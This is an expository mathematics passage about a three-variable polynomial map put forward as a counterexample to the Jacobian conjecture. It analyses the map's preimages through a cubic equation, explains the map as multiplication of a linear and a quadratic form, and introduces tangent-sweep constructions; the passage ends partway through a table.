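Solving a cubic equation in one unknown gives every point that F sends to a chosen target. Because a cubic can have three different roots, F can take the same value at three points even though it is invertible near every point.

### Points with the same image

We have a = u(u²z + y²(4 + 3xy)), b = y + 3x(u²z + y²(4 + 3xy)), and c = xγ.

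Take the posted point (1, −3/2, 13/2). Here xy = −3/2, so u and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2, and the bracket is

(1/4)(13/2) + (9/4)(−1/2) = 1/2.

Hence a = −1/4 and b = −3/2 + 3/2 = 0. Also γ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0, so c = 0. The same steps work for the other two posted points, and for three points whose coordinates are all integers:

| Point | u | Bracket | γ | Image (a, b, c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
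| (0, 0, −1/4) | 1 | −1/4 | 2 | (−1/4, 0, 0) |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | −1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | (−1/4, 0, 0) |
| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | −1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | (−1/4, 0, 0) |
| (0, 2, −16) | 1 | 0 | 2 | (0, 2, 0) |
| (−1, 2, 8) | −1 | 0 | 0 | (0, 2, 0) |
| (1, −1, 5) | 0 | 1 | 0 | (0, 2, 0) |

The blog post *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* points out that either triple rules out every kind of inverse, not just a polynomial one. No function can send (−1/4, 0, 0) back to three different points. The points are real, so F has no inverse as a map of real three-dimensional space either.

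The integer triple is a rescaled copy of one that de Bondt (2026), in *Alpöge's counterexample to the JC, Economic Stabilization, and Zhao's Vanishing Conjecture*, gives for the version of F that is approximately the identity near the origin. It belongs to a family. For every t ≠ 0, the points

(0, t, −4t²), (−2/t, t, 2t²) and (2/t, −t/2, 5t²/4)

all go to (0, t, 0). Only t = 2 and t = −2 make all nine coordinates integers.

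De Bondt's version of the map has integer coefficients and determinant 1, and it sends the integer points (0, 1, −8) and (−1, 1, 4) to the same value, (0, 1, 0). So the conjecture fails even in Keller's original integer setting.

### A proof from the factors of a and c

One can also prove that F has no polynomial inverse without finding points that share a value. The components of a polynomial automorphism never factor, but two of F's three components do, since a is u times the bracket and c is x times γ.

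An automorphism cannot have a component such as c = xγ, which is a product of two nonconstant polynomials. If F had a polynomial inverse G, substituting G into xγ would give a product of two polynomials in a, b and c. This product would equal c, because applying G and then F changes nothing. Since c has degree 1, one of the factors would have to be constant. Substituting F back in would then make x or γ constant, but neither is constant.

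This argument does not use the determinant. Białynicki-Birula and Rosenlicht proved that every injective polynomial map from ℂⁿ to itself is an automorphism, so the argument also shows that two distinct points have the same image, without identifying them.

An automorphism has a continuous inverse, so the points it sends to the plane c = 0 form one connected surface. The points that F sends there form two surfaces, x = 0 and γ = 0, which never meet because γ = 2 wherever x = 0. Whenever a component of a Keller map is a product of two factors, as xγ is here, the zero sets of those factors must be disjoint. At a common zero, the product rule would make all three partial derivatives of xγ vanish, leaving a row of zeros in the Jacobian matrix.

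A map can lack an inverse even when none of its components factors, so this test cannot show that an inverse exists. For example, adding 1 to a and to c gives a map that still has determinant −2 and still repeats values. None of its components factors, because each is linear in z and the coefficient of z has no factor in common with the remaining terms.

### A cubic equation for the preimages

To find all the preimages of a target (a, b, c), start with those that have x ≠ 0 and let

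s = u/x = y + 1/x.

The check of the determinant used formulas for a and b in terms of x, u and γ. Replacing u by sx and γ by c/x turns them into

a = −cs³ + s² + s/x,

b = −3cs² + 4s + 2/x.

The second equation gives 2/x = 3cs² − 4s + b. Substituting this into twice the first equation eliminates x and leaves

cs³ − 2s² + bs − 2a = 0.

The left side is the cubic φ(s). Its derivative is φ′(s) = 3cs² − 4s + b, which is the expression just found for 2/x. So every preimage with x ≠ 0 gives a root s of φ with φ′(s) = 2/x. Since 2/x is not zero, the root is simple, meaning it is not repeated.

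The steps also run backwards. Choose any simple root s of φ and set

x = 2/φ′(s), y = s − 1/x, z = (2x − 3x²y − c)/x³.

The formula for z makes the third output of F equal to c. Call the first two outputs a′ and b′. The point has y + 1/x = s, so the equations above hold with a′ and b′ in place of a and b. The equation 2/x = 3cs² − 4s + b′ gives b′ = b, and the cubic equation then gives a′ = a. The point is therefore a preimage of (a, b, c). Different roots give different points, because each point determines s = y + 1/x.

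Preimages with x = 0 exist only when c = 0, and then the only one is (0, b, a − 4b²). This point also corresponds to a root, in a sense that *Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets of Keller maps* makes precise. When c = 0, the cubic φ loses its leading term and becomes a quadratic, so one of its three roots is missing. For small nonzero c, that root s is close to 2/c. There φ′(s) is close to 4/c, so x is close to c/2, and a slightly finer estimate puts y close to b. As c tends to 0, the root goes to infinity, but the point it produces tends to (0, b, a − 4b²).

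If the root at infinity counts as a simple root when c = 0, the preimages of every target correspond exactly to the simple roots of φ. A point of the source is therefore the same as a cubic φ with one simple root marked, or equivalently with that root's linear factor split off.

### One target worked through

Take the target (−1, −1, 1). Its cubic is

φ(s) = s³ − 2s² − s + 2 = (s − 1)(s + 1)(s − 2),

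with derivative φ′(s) = 3s² − 4s − 1. The recipe gives three preimages:

| Root s | φ′(s) | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −1 | 2 | 9 |
| −1 | 6 | 1/3 | −4 | 27 |
| 2 | 3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | −9/8 |

Substituting the first point, (−1, 2, 9), into F confirms the result. There, u = −1, the bracket is 9 − 8 = 1, and γ = 2 + 6 − 9 = −1, so the image is (−1, 2 − 3, 1) = (−1, −1, 1).

The same method gives Alpöge's triple. For the target (−1/4, 0, 0), the cubic reduces to −2s² + 1/2, which has roots 1/2 and −1/2. Since φ′(s) = −4s, these roots give (x, y) = (−1, 3/2) and (1, −3/2), respectively. The root at infinity gives the point (0, 0, −1/4).

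### Three preimages, one or none

A cubic has three different roots unless its discriminant is zero. The discriminant of φ is 4D, where

D = b² − 16a − b³c + 18abc − 27a²c².

If D ≠ 0, all three roots are simple and the target has three preimages. Almost every target has D ≠ 0, so the geometric degree of F is 3.

If D = 0, at least two roots coincide, and repeated roots give no preimages. Usually there is one double root and one simple root, so the target has a single preimage. For example, the target (0, 1, 1) has φ(s) = s(s − 1)², and its only preimage, (2, −1/2, 9/8), comes from the simple root 0.

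The remaining possibility is a triple root r, with φ(s) = c(s − r)³. Comparing the coefficients of s² gives 3cr = 2. Hence c ≠ 0 and r = 2/(3c), and the other two coefficients give

a = 4/(27c²) and b = 4/(3c).

These targets have no preimage. They form a curve with one point for each nonzero c, and every point of ℂ³ outside it has a preimage. The curve is a single scaling orbit, as Shaska notes, so checking one point is enough. At c = 1 the target is (4/27, 4/3, 1) and the cubic is (s − 2/3)³.

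| Target | Roots of φ | Number of preimages |
|---|---|---|
| D ≠ 0 | three simple roots | 3 |
| D = 0, off the omitted curve | one double, one simple | 1 |
| (4/(27c²), 4/(3c), c) with c ≠ 0 | one triple | 0 |

No target has exactly two preimages. On the plane c = 0, D simplifies to b² − 16a, so a target there has one preimage if b² = 16a and three otherwise. The origin satisfies b² = 16a, and its only preimage under F is the origin itself.

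Gao reaches the same counts by a slightly different route. His unknown is w = cs, for which the equation becomes

w³ − 2w² + bcw − 2ac² = 0.

This is c²φ(s), so for c ≠ 0 the two cubics have matching roots with the same multiplicities, and his way of computing x, y and z becomes the one above. He interprets the roots geometrically as marking tangent lines of a plane curve. When c = 0, his equation becomes w³ − 2w² = 0 for all a and b, so he finds the preimages of points in that plane directly. His classification has the same three cases, the same omitted curve and the same polynomial written with the opposite sign.

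The same counts hold over the real numbers, except when D is negative. If a, b and c are real and D is positive, φ has three real roots and the target has three real preimages. If D is negative, φ has one real root and two complex ones, so only one preimage is real.

A target with rational coordinates and c ≠ 0 has a rational preimage only if φ has a rational simple root, and most cubics with rational coefficients have no rational root. For example, the target (1, 0, 1) gives s³ − 2s² − 2. The only candidates for a rational root are ±1 and ±2, and none of them is a root. Shaska uses Hilbert's irreducibility theorem to show that almost no target with rational coordinates has a rational preimage, even though almost every target has three complex preimages.

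### Where the missing preimages go

Although the preimages of a point under a Keller map can never collide, their number drops from three to one for this map on the surface D = 0. The point corresponding to a root s of φ has x-coordinate x = 2/φ′(s). When two roots approach each other, φ′ tends to zero at both, so the x-coordinates of the two corresponding points go to infinity.

The target (0, 1, 1) has D = 0, and the targets (0, 1 − ε², 1) approach it as ε shrinks. For these,

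φ(s) = s(s − 1 − ε)(s − 1 + ε),

so the roots are 0, 1 + ε and 1 − ε. The last two roots give points with

x = 1/(ε(1 + ε)) and x = −1/(ε(1 − ε)).

Both points have y = 1 − ε², and their z-coordinates tend to 0. The x-coordinates of the three preimages are as follows:

| ε | Root 1 + ε | Root 1 − ε | Root 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.09 | −11.11 | 2.0202 |
| 0.01 | 99.01 | −101.01 | 2.0002 |
| 0.001 | 999.00 | −1001.00 | 2.000002 |

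The third preimage converges to (2, −1/2, 9/8), the only preimage of (0, 1, 1). The other two go to infinity in opposite directions while their images converge to a finite point, so F is not proper.

Gao also derives an equation for the x-coordinates alone. In the notation used here it is

Dx³ − (4 − 3bc)x + 2c = 0.

For the target (−1, −1, 1) the cubic becomes 9x³ − 7x + 2 = 0, with roots −1, 1/3 and 2/3. The cubic has no x² term, so the three x-coordinates always add up to zero. As D tends to 0, the leading coefficient vanishes. If 4 − 3bc stays away from zero, two solutions then grow like ±√((4 − 3bc)/D) and the third tends to 2c/(4 − 3bc). On the omitted curve bc = 4/3, so 4 − 3bc is also zero and only the constant term 2c is left. As a target approaches that curve, all three preimages go to infinity.

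This equation is less reliable than φ for counting preimages, because two points of a fibre can have the same x-coordinate. The target (0, 8/9, 1) has two preimages with x = 9/4, one with y = 8/9 and the other with y = −4/9. For this target, the equation in x has a double root, although φ has three simple roots.

When D ≠ 0, the inverse function theorem gives an inverse of F near each of the target's three preimages, so every nearby target has one preimage close to each of them. No target has more than three preimages, so nearby targets have no others that could go to infinity. The surface D = 0 is therefore exactly the set of targets near which F fails to be proper.

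The surface has a simple description in terms of the repeated root r. Solving φ(r) = φ′(r) = 0 for a and b gives

a = r² − cr³ and b = 4r − 3cr²,

where r and c can be any complex numbers. When c ≠ 0 the third root is 2/c − 2r, and it coincides with r exactly on the omitted curve. At fixed c the surface is a plane curve with parameter r, and both derivatives, 2r − 3cr² and 4 − 6cr, vanish at r = 2/(3c). So the surface has a sharp edge, a line of cusps, along the curve that F misses.

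The surface D = 0 had to have a singularity. Jelonek proved in *A note on the Jacobian conjecture* that a polynomial map of ℂⁿ takes every value in ℂⁿ if its Jacobian determinant is never zero and the set where it fails to be proper is smooth. F misses a curve, so D = 0, the set where F fails to be proper, cannot be smooth. An earlier theorem of Jelonek's, which Gao cites, shows that the set where such a map fails to be proper is always either empty or a hypersurface. In three dimensions a hypersurface is a surface, so preimages could not have escaped to infinity over isolated points or curves alone.

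Because two preimages escape to infinity as ε → 0, they can also swap places, which is impossible for a proper Keller map. As ε² goes once around a small circle about zero in the complex plane, the target (0, 1 − ε², 1) returns to its starting point, but ε becomes −ε. This turns 1/(ε(1 + ε)) into −1/(ε(1 − ε)), so the two distant preimages swap. For a proper Keller map, shrinking the loop to a point shows that no swap can occur, but here the loop can't shrink to a point without crossing the surface D = 0, where the two preimages are missing.

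### Agreement with the older theorems

Before 2026, mathematicians had proved the conjecture under several extra assumptions, and F must violate each of them. If F satisfied one, either the corresponding theorem or the calculation for F would be wrong.

The first assumption is that the map is proper. Pissolato cites Bass, Connell and Wright for the theorem that a Keller map is proper if and only if it is invertible. The escaping preimages show that F is not proper.

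Keller's 1939 theorem covers birational maps, those whose inverse can be written with quotients of polynomials. F is not birational because a typical target has three preimages, and such an inverse would give only one wherever its denominators are nonzero.

This also follows from treating φ as a polynomial in a, b, c and s together. In φ, a occurs only in the term −2a. If φ were a product of two polynomials, only one of them could contain a, and the other would have to divide −2 and so be constant. Hence φ does not factor. By Gauss's lemma, it doesn't factor even if quotients of polynomials in a, b and c are allowed as coefficients, so no such quotient is a root. The cubic formula does express s in terms of a, b and c, but it needs square roots and cube roots.

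A map is Galois if, given any one preimage of a typical point, all the others can be written as quotients of polynomials in its coordinates. The folding map (x, y) ↦ (x², y) is Galois because the other preimage is always (−x, y) when one is (x, y). Andrew Campbell proved that a Galois Keller map over the complex numbers is an automorphism, and Michael Razar and David Wright independently proved it over more general fields.

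For F, one preimage does not determine the others in this way. Suppose a preimage (x, y, z) is known, with c ≠ 0. Dividing φ by the known linear factor leaves a quadratic for the other two roots, and multiplying those roots by c gives

1 − γu/2 ± ½√((3γu − 2)² − 8γ).

At the preimage (−1, 2, 9) of (−1, −1, 1), both u and γ equal −1. The number under the square root is 1 + 8 = 9, and the formula gives 2 and −1, which are the other two roots. In general, the square root does not simplify. The expression under it, as a quadratic in u, has discriminant 288γ³, which is not identically zero, so the expression is not a perfect square.

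Shaska and *Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets of Keller maps* reach the same conclusion through Galois theory. Moving the target point around suitable loops permutes its three preimages in all six possible ways, whereas a Galois map of degree 3 would give only the three cyclic permutations. So the identity is the only map given by quotients of polynomials that sends every typical point to a point with the same image. The sign change that swaps two of Alpöge's points does not contradict this, because it changes the image of any point where b or c is nonzero.

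The way preimages go to infinity suggests why the Galois theorem is true. If a Keller map F is not injective, some loop around a surface in the target must exchange preimages, and the exchanged preimages go to infinity as the target point approaches the surface. In a Galois map the preimages are interchangeable, so if some go to infinity there, all of them do, and the map misses almost the whole surface. This is impossible because, if the surface has equation h = 0, the polynomial h(F) would have no zeros and so would be constant. The outputs of F would then satisfy a polynomial relation, and the Jacobian determinant would be zero.

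F avoids this because only two of its three preimages escape at a typical point of D = 0. The third remains, and the points with no preimage form only a curve. If there were just two preimages, none would remain, which is why the Galois theorem covers every map of geometric degree 2. F has geometric degree 3, the smallest possible for a counterexample.

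## The map as multiplication of a linear and a quadratic form

F has sixteen terms when written out, but it amounts to multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. Each point of the source corresponds to such a pair, and the coefficients of their product, a cubic, give the target point. A typical cubic has three linear factors. Any of them can be the linear polynomial, with the product of the other two as the quadratic, so a typical target point has three preimages.

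Andy Jiang, a postdoctoral fellow at Academia Sinica in Taiwan, posted this explanation on X on July 20, less than ten hours after Alpöge's post, and credited it to "GPT". Tao worked through it on his blog the next day, using as little algebraic geometry as he could. In his version, one coincidence in a pair of short equations explains most of the formula's seemingly miraculous features.

### Three ways to split a cubic

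A form is a polynomial whose terms all have the same degree. Take a linear form and a quadratic form in two variables X and Y:

L = pX + qY and Q = kX² + mXY + nY².

(Tao calls these coefficients a to e, which would clash with the outputs of F.) Their product is the cubic form

LQ = pkX³ + (pm + qk)X²Y + (pn + qm)XY² + qnY³.

The pair (L, Q) has five coefficients and the product has four, so multiplication is a polynomial map from ℂ⁵ to ℂ⁴.

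Over the complex numbers every cubic form is a product of three linear forms, L₁L₂L₃. If no two of them are proportional, the cubic splits into a linear and a quadratic form in three essentially different ways:

L₁ · (L₂L₃), L₂ · (L₁L₃) and L₃ · (L₁L₂).

But each of these gives infinitely many pairs, because λL and Q/λ have the same product as L and Q for every nonzero number λ. A counterexample cannot map a whole curve to one point, so the construction must keep only one pair from each family.

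### The resultant

The resultant of L and Q is the determinant of the matrix with rows (p, q, 0), (0, p, q) and (k, m, n):

Res(L, Q) = p²n − pqm + q²k.

This is the value of Q at X = q, Y = −p, where L vanishes. So the resultant is zero exactly when L is zero or divides Q.

Replacing L by λL and Q by Q/λ multiplies the resultant by λ, since it has degree 2 in the coefficients of L and degree 1 in those of Q. If the resultant is not zero, exactly one choice of λ makes it equal to 1. The condition

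Res(L, Q) = 1

therefore picks one pair from each family. It also rules out repeated factors: if L divides the cubic twice, it divides Q, and the resultant is zero however one scales the pair. A pair with resultant 1 thus amounts to a cubic form with one unrepeated factor chosen, just as each preimage under F corresponds to a simple root of φ.

Multiplication is locally injective on pairs (L, Q) with resultant 1. A root of a form is a ratio X : Y at which the form vanishes. Because the resultant is nonzero, the root of L differs from both roots of Q. Small changes to the coefficients move the roots only a little, so the product of any nearby pair has one root close to that of L and two close to those of Q. Two nearby pairs with the same product must therefore have linear forms with the same root. One linear form is then λ times the other, and λ = 1 because both resultants are 1, so the pairs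 are identical. The argument works even if Q has a double root, because it only requires the root of L to differ from those of Q.

Tao proves the same result after changing variables to send the root of L to infinity. He can do this because a linear change of X and Y with determinant 1 preserves the resultant.

The result also follows from calculus. The four coefficients of LQ and the resultant are five functions of p, q, k, m and n. Their Jacobian determinant is −Res(L, Q)², which equals −1 wherever the resultant is 1. So at those points, no direction keeps both the resultant and the product LQ constant to first order.

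The pairs with resultant 1 form a four-dimensional space, as do the cubics. The space of pairs is not a copy of ℂ⁴. If it were, multiplication would already be a counterexample in four variables. L cannot be zero, and for each nonzero L the equation Res(L, Q) = 1 is one linear condition on the three coefficients of Q, which leaves a plane of possible forms Q. So the space looks like ℂ² without its origin, with one of these planes attached to each point. It differs from ℂ⁴ because a three-dimensional sphere around the missing origin cannot shrink to a point within it, while any three-dimensional sphere in ℂ⁴ can.

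### Cutting down to three dimensions

Tao's way round this is to keep only the cubics whose X²Y coefficient is 1. The other three coefficients are free, so the target is ℂ³. The source is the set W of all (p, q, k, m, n) with

p²n − pqm + q²k = 1 and pm + qk = 1.

Multiplication is still locally injective on W, and a typical cubic in the slice still has three splittings. The remaining step is to show that W is isomorphic to ℂ³, with polynomial maps in both directions.

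Consider first the part of W where p has some fixed nonzero value. There the two equations can be solved for m and n:

m = (1 − qk)/p and n = (1 + pqm − q²k)/p².

Any q and k are allowed, so this part of W is a plane.

When p = 0, the equations shrink to

q²k = 1 and qk = 1.

Dividing one by the other gives q = 1, and then k = 1. The coefficients m and n no longer appear, so they can take any values, and this part of W is also a plane. Tao calls the single solution q = k = 1 a key miracle. Bézout's theorem bounds the number of common solutions by the product of the degrees, so a cubic and a quadratic equation in two unknowns could have up to six. With two solutions, W would have had two separate planes over p = 0, and with none it would have had no points there.

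W is therefore a family of planes, one for each value of p. The coordinates q and k work on every plane except p = 0, where both equal 1 everywhere, so we need coordinates that work on all the planes. Tao finds them by estimating how q and k approach 1 as p tends to 0. The same steps can be written as exact algebra.

Substituting pm = 1 − qk into the resultant equation gives

p²n + 2q²k = 1 + q.

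Now replace qk by 1 − pm and collect terms:

q = 1 + p(2qm − pn).

So q − 1 is p times a polynomial. Call that polynomial y:

y = 2qm − pn and q = 1 + py.

For k, ignore multiples of p² for the moment. Since q² = 1 + 2py up to such multiples, the equation p²n + 2q²k = 1 + q becomes

2(1 + 2py)k = 2 + py.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − 2py gives 2k = 2 − 3py, again up to multiples of p². So k differs from 1 − (3/2)py by p² times a polynomial in the coordinates of W. Writing that polynomial as −z/2,

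k = 1 − (3/2)py − (1/2)p²z.

Tao's formula for the remainder, in the letters used here, gives

z = 9n − 4m² − 2kn − 12qm² − 6qkn.

Thus p, y and z are all polynomials in the original five coefficients.

To go back, substitute the expressions for q and k into the formulas for m and n. The divisions by p and p² now come out exactly:

m = (1/2)(y + 3py² + pz + p²yz),

n = (1 + py)²z + y²(4 + 3py).

The coefficient 3/2 in k makes the second division possible. With any other coefficient, the numerator of n would contain a term in p alone, and n would go to infinity as p tended to 0. At p = 0 the formulas give m = y/2 and n = z + 4y², which reach every point of the plane that had to be added.

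The points of W correspond one-to-one with the choices of p, y and z. W is a copy of ℂ³, so multiplication on W is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture.

This argument proves that the determinant is constant without expanding it. The resultant and the X²Y coefficient do not change along W. If some direction along W also left the other three coefficients of LQ unchanged to first order, then all five functions would be unchanged to first order in that direction, and their Jacobian determinant would be 0, not −1. So the Jacobian determinant of the three-variable map has no zeros, which makes it constant. Its value can be read off at the origin.

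### Back to Alpöge's formula

Put p = x. Then q = 1 + xy = u, and

k = (1/2)(2 − 3xy − x²z) = γ/2.

The formula for n becomes u²z + y²(4 + 3xy), the long bracket in Alpöge's map. So

L = xX + uY,

Q = (γ/2)X² + mXY + nY²,

LQ = (c/2)X³ + X²Y + (b/2)XY² + aY³.

Both a and c factor because the first and last coefficients of LQ are each a single product, which gives c/2 = x · γ/2 and a = un. The XY² coefficient is a sum of two products, b/2 = xn + um. Since y = 2um − xn, b equals y + 3xn, so the bracket also appears in b.

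Tao's version lists the outputs in the opposite order, uses b/2 and c/2 instead of b and c, and has −z/2 as its third variable. Its Jacobian determinant is −1. Switching the third variable to z divides the determinant by −2, doubling two outputs multiplies it by 4, and reversing the order of all three outputs changes its sign, so Alpöge's version has determinant −2.

The cubic φ from the calculation of the fibres is the same cubic form with one variable removed. Setting X = s and Y = −1 in LQ gives φ(s)/2. The factor L vanishes there when s = u/x, which is how s was defined. At that root,

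φ′(s) = 2x · Q(u/x, −1) = (2/x) · Q(u, −x) = 2/x,

because Q(u, −x) is the resultant. The recipe x = 2/φ′(s) therefore expresses the condition Res(L, Q) = 1.

When c = 0, φ loses a root, but the form LQ has no X³ term and so is divisible by Y. The "root at infinity" is this factor Y, which is a factor like any other. *Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets of Keller maps* also uses a cubic form in two variables for this reason, but it argues in the opposite direction to Tao. It starts from Alpöge's formula and recovers the marked root as u : x.

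Multiplying forms also explains the scaling symmetry. Replacing Y by tY in both L and Q, then dividing L by t, changes the coefficients of L to x/t and u and those of Q to γ/2, tm and t²n. The resultant and the X²Y coefficient of the product both remain 1, and a, b and c scale as before.

### The three posted points as three factors

Alpöge's three points all have the image (−1/4, 0, 0), which corresponds to the cubic form

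X²Y − Y³/4 = Y(X − Y/2)(X + Y/2).

Each factor gives one of the points.

The first choice is L = Y. The other two factors then multiply to Q = X² − Y²/4. L vanishes at X = 1, Y = 0, where Q equals 1, so the resultant is already 1. Comparing coefficients gives x = 0, u = 1, m = 0 and n = −1/4. Therefore y = 2um − xn = 0. When x = 0, n = z + 4y², so z = −1/4.

For L = X − Y/2, the quadratic form is Y(X + Y/2) = XY + Y²/2. Its value at X = −1/2, Y = −1 is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, so again no rescaling is needed. Now x = 1 and 1 + xy = −1/2, so y = −3/2. With k = 0, m = 1 and n = 1/2, the formula for z gives 9/2 − 4 + 6 = 13/2.

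Taking X + Y/2 as the linear factor leaves the quadratic Y(X − Y/2), and this time their resultant is −1. Changing the sign of both forms makes the resultant 1 without changing their product, so L = −X − Y/2, which gives x = −1 at the third point.

| Factor | L after scaling | Q after scaling | Point (x, y, z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y | Y | X² − Y²/4 | (0, 0, −1/4) |
| X − Y/2 | X − Y/2 | XY + Y²/2 | (1, −3/2, 13/2) |
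| X + Y/2 | −X − Y/2 | −XY + Y²/2 | (−1, 3/2, 13/2) |

In the last two rows, Y is a factor of Q, so Q has no X² term and both points lie on the surface γ = 0.

### Why this slice and not another

Fixing the X²Y coefficient is one of many ways to cut the space of cubics down to three dimensions. In general, a slice consists of the cubics whose coefficients satisfy one linear equation with a nonzero right-hand side. Tao writes the left-hand side as a third-order differential operator applied to the cubic. For instance, differentiating a cubic form twice with respect to X and once with respect to Y gives twice its X²Y coefficient.

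Such operators factor into three first-order ones, just as cubic forms factor into linear forms. Linear changes of X and Y can carry any three distinct factors, up to scale, to any other three. Apart from such changes, then, all that matters is whether factors repeat, and there are only three kinds of slice:

| Example of a slice | Factors of the operator | Is the source ℂ³? |
|---|---|---|
| X³ coefficient + Y³ coefficient = 1 | all different | no |
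| X²Y coefficient = 1 | two equal, one different | yes |
| X³ coefficient = 1 | all equal | no |

In the last case, the X³ coefficient is 1, so pk = 1 and p is never zero on the source. A polynomial that is never zero on ℂ³ must be constant, but p is not constant on the source, so this case is excluded.

For three different factors, the equations are pk + qn = 1 and Res(L, Q) = 1. For every nonzero L, these are two independent linear conditions on the coefficients of Q, so the possible Q form a line. The source is therefore ℂ² without its origin, with a line attached to each point. It still has the hole that ruled out the four-dimensional space.

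For the X²Y slice, each L with p ≠ 0 also has a line of possible forms Q. When p = 0, the possible forms Q make up a plane if q = 1, and there are none otherwise.

Tao verified this in coordinates but said he had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation. Working without AI, Remy van Dobben de Bruyn gave one in blog posts later that week and then in *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line*. His criterion concerns the position of the slice relative to the perfect cubes.

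If we treat forms that differ only by a nonzero factor as the same, linear forms make up the projective line ℙ¹, quadratic forms the projective plane ℙ² and cubic forms projective three-space ℙ³, and multiplication maps ℙ¹ × ℙ² to ℙ³. Let H be the plane of cubics with no X²Y term. We remove H from ℙ³, and we remove from ℙ¹ × ℙ² every pair whose product lies in H or whose forms share a root. Each remaining pair can be rescaled in exactly one way so that its resultant and the X²Y coefficient of its product both equal 1, so the remaining pairs correspond one-to-one to the points of W.

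The perfect cubes (eX + fY)³ form a curve in ℙ³, called the small diagonal because all three roots coincide along it. A plane meets this curve in three points, counted with multiplicity, which are usually distinct. The plane is tangent to the curve if two of the points coincide, and osculating if all three do. Van Dobben de Bruyn proved that the source is ℂ³ if and only if the plane H is tangent but not osculating.

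The X²Y coefficient of (eX + fY)³ is 3e²f. It has a double zero at e = 0, where the cube is Y³ up to scale, and a simple zero at f = 0, where the cube is X³ up to scale. So H is tangent to the curve at Y³ and crosses it transversally at X³. The plane of cubics with no X³ term is osculating, because the X³ coefficient is e³, which has a triple zero. For the remaining kind of slice, the X³ and Y³ coefficients add up to e³ + f³, which has three different zeros.

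Tangency matters because it affects which quadratic forms Q have to be removed for a fixed L. Those sharing a root with L form a line in ℙ², and those whose product with L lies in H usually form another. For L = Y, however, both conditions mean that Q has no X² term, so the lines coincide. In general, they coincide when H is tangent at the cube of L, which is the source of Tao's coincidence at p = 0.

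A count shows why they must coincide for exactly one L. Over a finite field with N elements, removing two different lines from ℙ² leaves N² − N points, and removing a single line leaves N². The projective line has N + 1 points. If the lines coincide at r of them, the number of pairs left is

(N + 1)(N² − N) + rN = N³ + (r − 1)N.

Three-dimensional space has N³ points, so r must be 1. Van Dobben de Bruyn's proof uses an algebraic version of this count that works over any field. He found the converse more surprising. If r is 1 and the degrees of the removed surfaces satisfy a simple condition, then the source is three-dimensional space. To prove this, he projects the problem down to a surface, then replaces points by curves and curves by points until what remains is recognisably a plane.

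Jiang's post already contained the tangency condition. Many later explanations online showed only that a suitable plane H exists, whereas van Dobben de Bruyn's theorem also excludes the other two kinds of plane. The theorem applies more generally to families of projective spaces of any dimension over ℙ¹ with two families of hyperplanes removed.

### An earlier map from quadratics

Factoring a quadratic instead of a cubic gives a similar map in two variables, but with a pole. Vitushkin (1999), in *Evaluation of the Jacobian of a rational transformation of C^2*, constructed maps of ℂ² that have constant nonzero Jacobian determinant but no inverse. The components of these maps are quotients of polynomials.

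To see how such a map can arise, take the quadratics s² + gs + h with one root s marked. Let w = 2s + g, the derivative at that root, and let v = sw. Expressing g and h in terms of v and w gives the map

(v, w) ↦ (w − 2v/w, v²/w² − v).

Its Jacobian determinant is 1 wherever w ≠ 0. Since g² − 4h = w², a quadratic with two different roots has two preimages, one for each square root of g² − 4h. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2), for example, both go to (0, −1), which corresponds to s² − 1. One of Vitushkin's examples also has a pole along a line and, away from that line, is two-to-one onto the complement of a discriminant curve.

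The Galois theorem rules out Keller maps of geometric degree 2, so no polynomial map could do this. Setting the resultant of two linear forms L₁ and L₂ to 1 also does not fix their scaling, because replacing them with λL₁ and L₂/λ leaves the resultant unchanged for any nonzero λ.

The source of the map above excludes the line w = 0, because a marked root with derivative zero would be a double root. Alpöge's map has no such gap, because the factor Y supplies the plane x = 0.

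## Tangent lines of a curve and counterexamples of every geometric degree from three up

F can also be described using tangent lines. Three tangent lines of a certain plane curve pass through a typical point of the plane, and each gives one preimage under F. Other curves have four, five or more tangent lines through a typical point, and some of these curves give counterexamples with that many preimages.

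Gallagher published a family of such maps on July 20, 2026, in the preprint *An infinite family of counterexamples to the Jacobian Conjecture in dimension three*. Speyer's first blog post about F, *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line*, appeared the same day, and Speyer explained the geometry of Gallagher's maps in a note of July 23. Gao credits Speyer with the name "tangent sweep" and gives a self-contained account of the construction.

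### Sweeping out the tangent lines

Take a plane curve that passes through the point (p(w), q(w)) at time w, where p and q are polynomials with

q′ = wp′/2 and q(0) = 0.

The velocity (p′, q′) is then p′/2 times the vector (2, w). So (2, w) points along the tangent line at w, and the slope of that line is w/2. The sweep is the map that sends (γ, w) to

(X, Y) = (p(w) + 2γ, q(w) + γw).

This is a point on the tangent line at w, and γ measures how far along the line it lies from the point of contact. The Jacobian matrix of the sweep has rows (2, p′) and (w, q′ + γ), so its determinant is

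2(q′ + γ) − wp′ = 2γ.

The determinant vanishes only at γ = 0, which the sweep maps to the curve itself. Moving along the velocity vector (p′, q′) instead would work for a general curve, but the determinant would then be γ(p′q″ − p″q′), which also vanishes at inflection points. The condition on q′ avoids this but allows only special curves.

To find the preimages of a point (X, Y), solve the first equation for γ, which gives γ = (X − p(w))/2. The second equation then becomes

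W(w) = q(w) + w(X − p(w))/2 − Y = 0.

This means that the tangent line at w passes through (X, Y), so (X, Y) has one preimage under the sweep for each such line. If p has degree m, then W has degree m + 1 and its leading coefficient does not depend on X or Y. A typical point therefore lies on m + 1 tangent lines.

The simplest case is p = w and q = w²/4, which gives the parabola Y = X²/4. For the point (0, −1), the equation is w² = 4, so two tangent lines pass through the point, touching the parabola at (2, 1) and (−2, 1). As the point moves up towards the parabola, the two lines come together.

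The derivative of W shows when this happens in general. Because q′ = wp′/2, two of its terms cancel and leave

W′(w) = (X − p(w))/2 = γ.

A root is therefore repeated exactly when γ = 0, that is, when the point (X, Y) is itself the point of contact.

### Cancelling the factor γ

The sweep is not a Keller map, because its determinant 2γ is not constant. To cancel γ, bring in a third variable and set

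u = 1 + xy, γ = 2 − κxy − x²z and w = γu,

where κ is a number to be chosen later. (It is 3 for F.) Apply the sweep to γ and w, let c = γx, and divide X by c and Y by c². The result is the map

(x, y, z) ↦ (Y/c², X/c, c).

The determinant is the product of the determinants of four steps:

| Step | Determinant |
|---|---|
| (x, y, z) to (x, u, γ) | −x³ |
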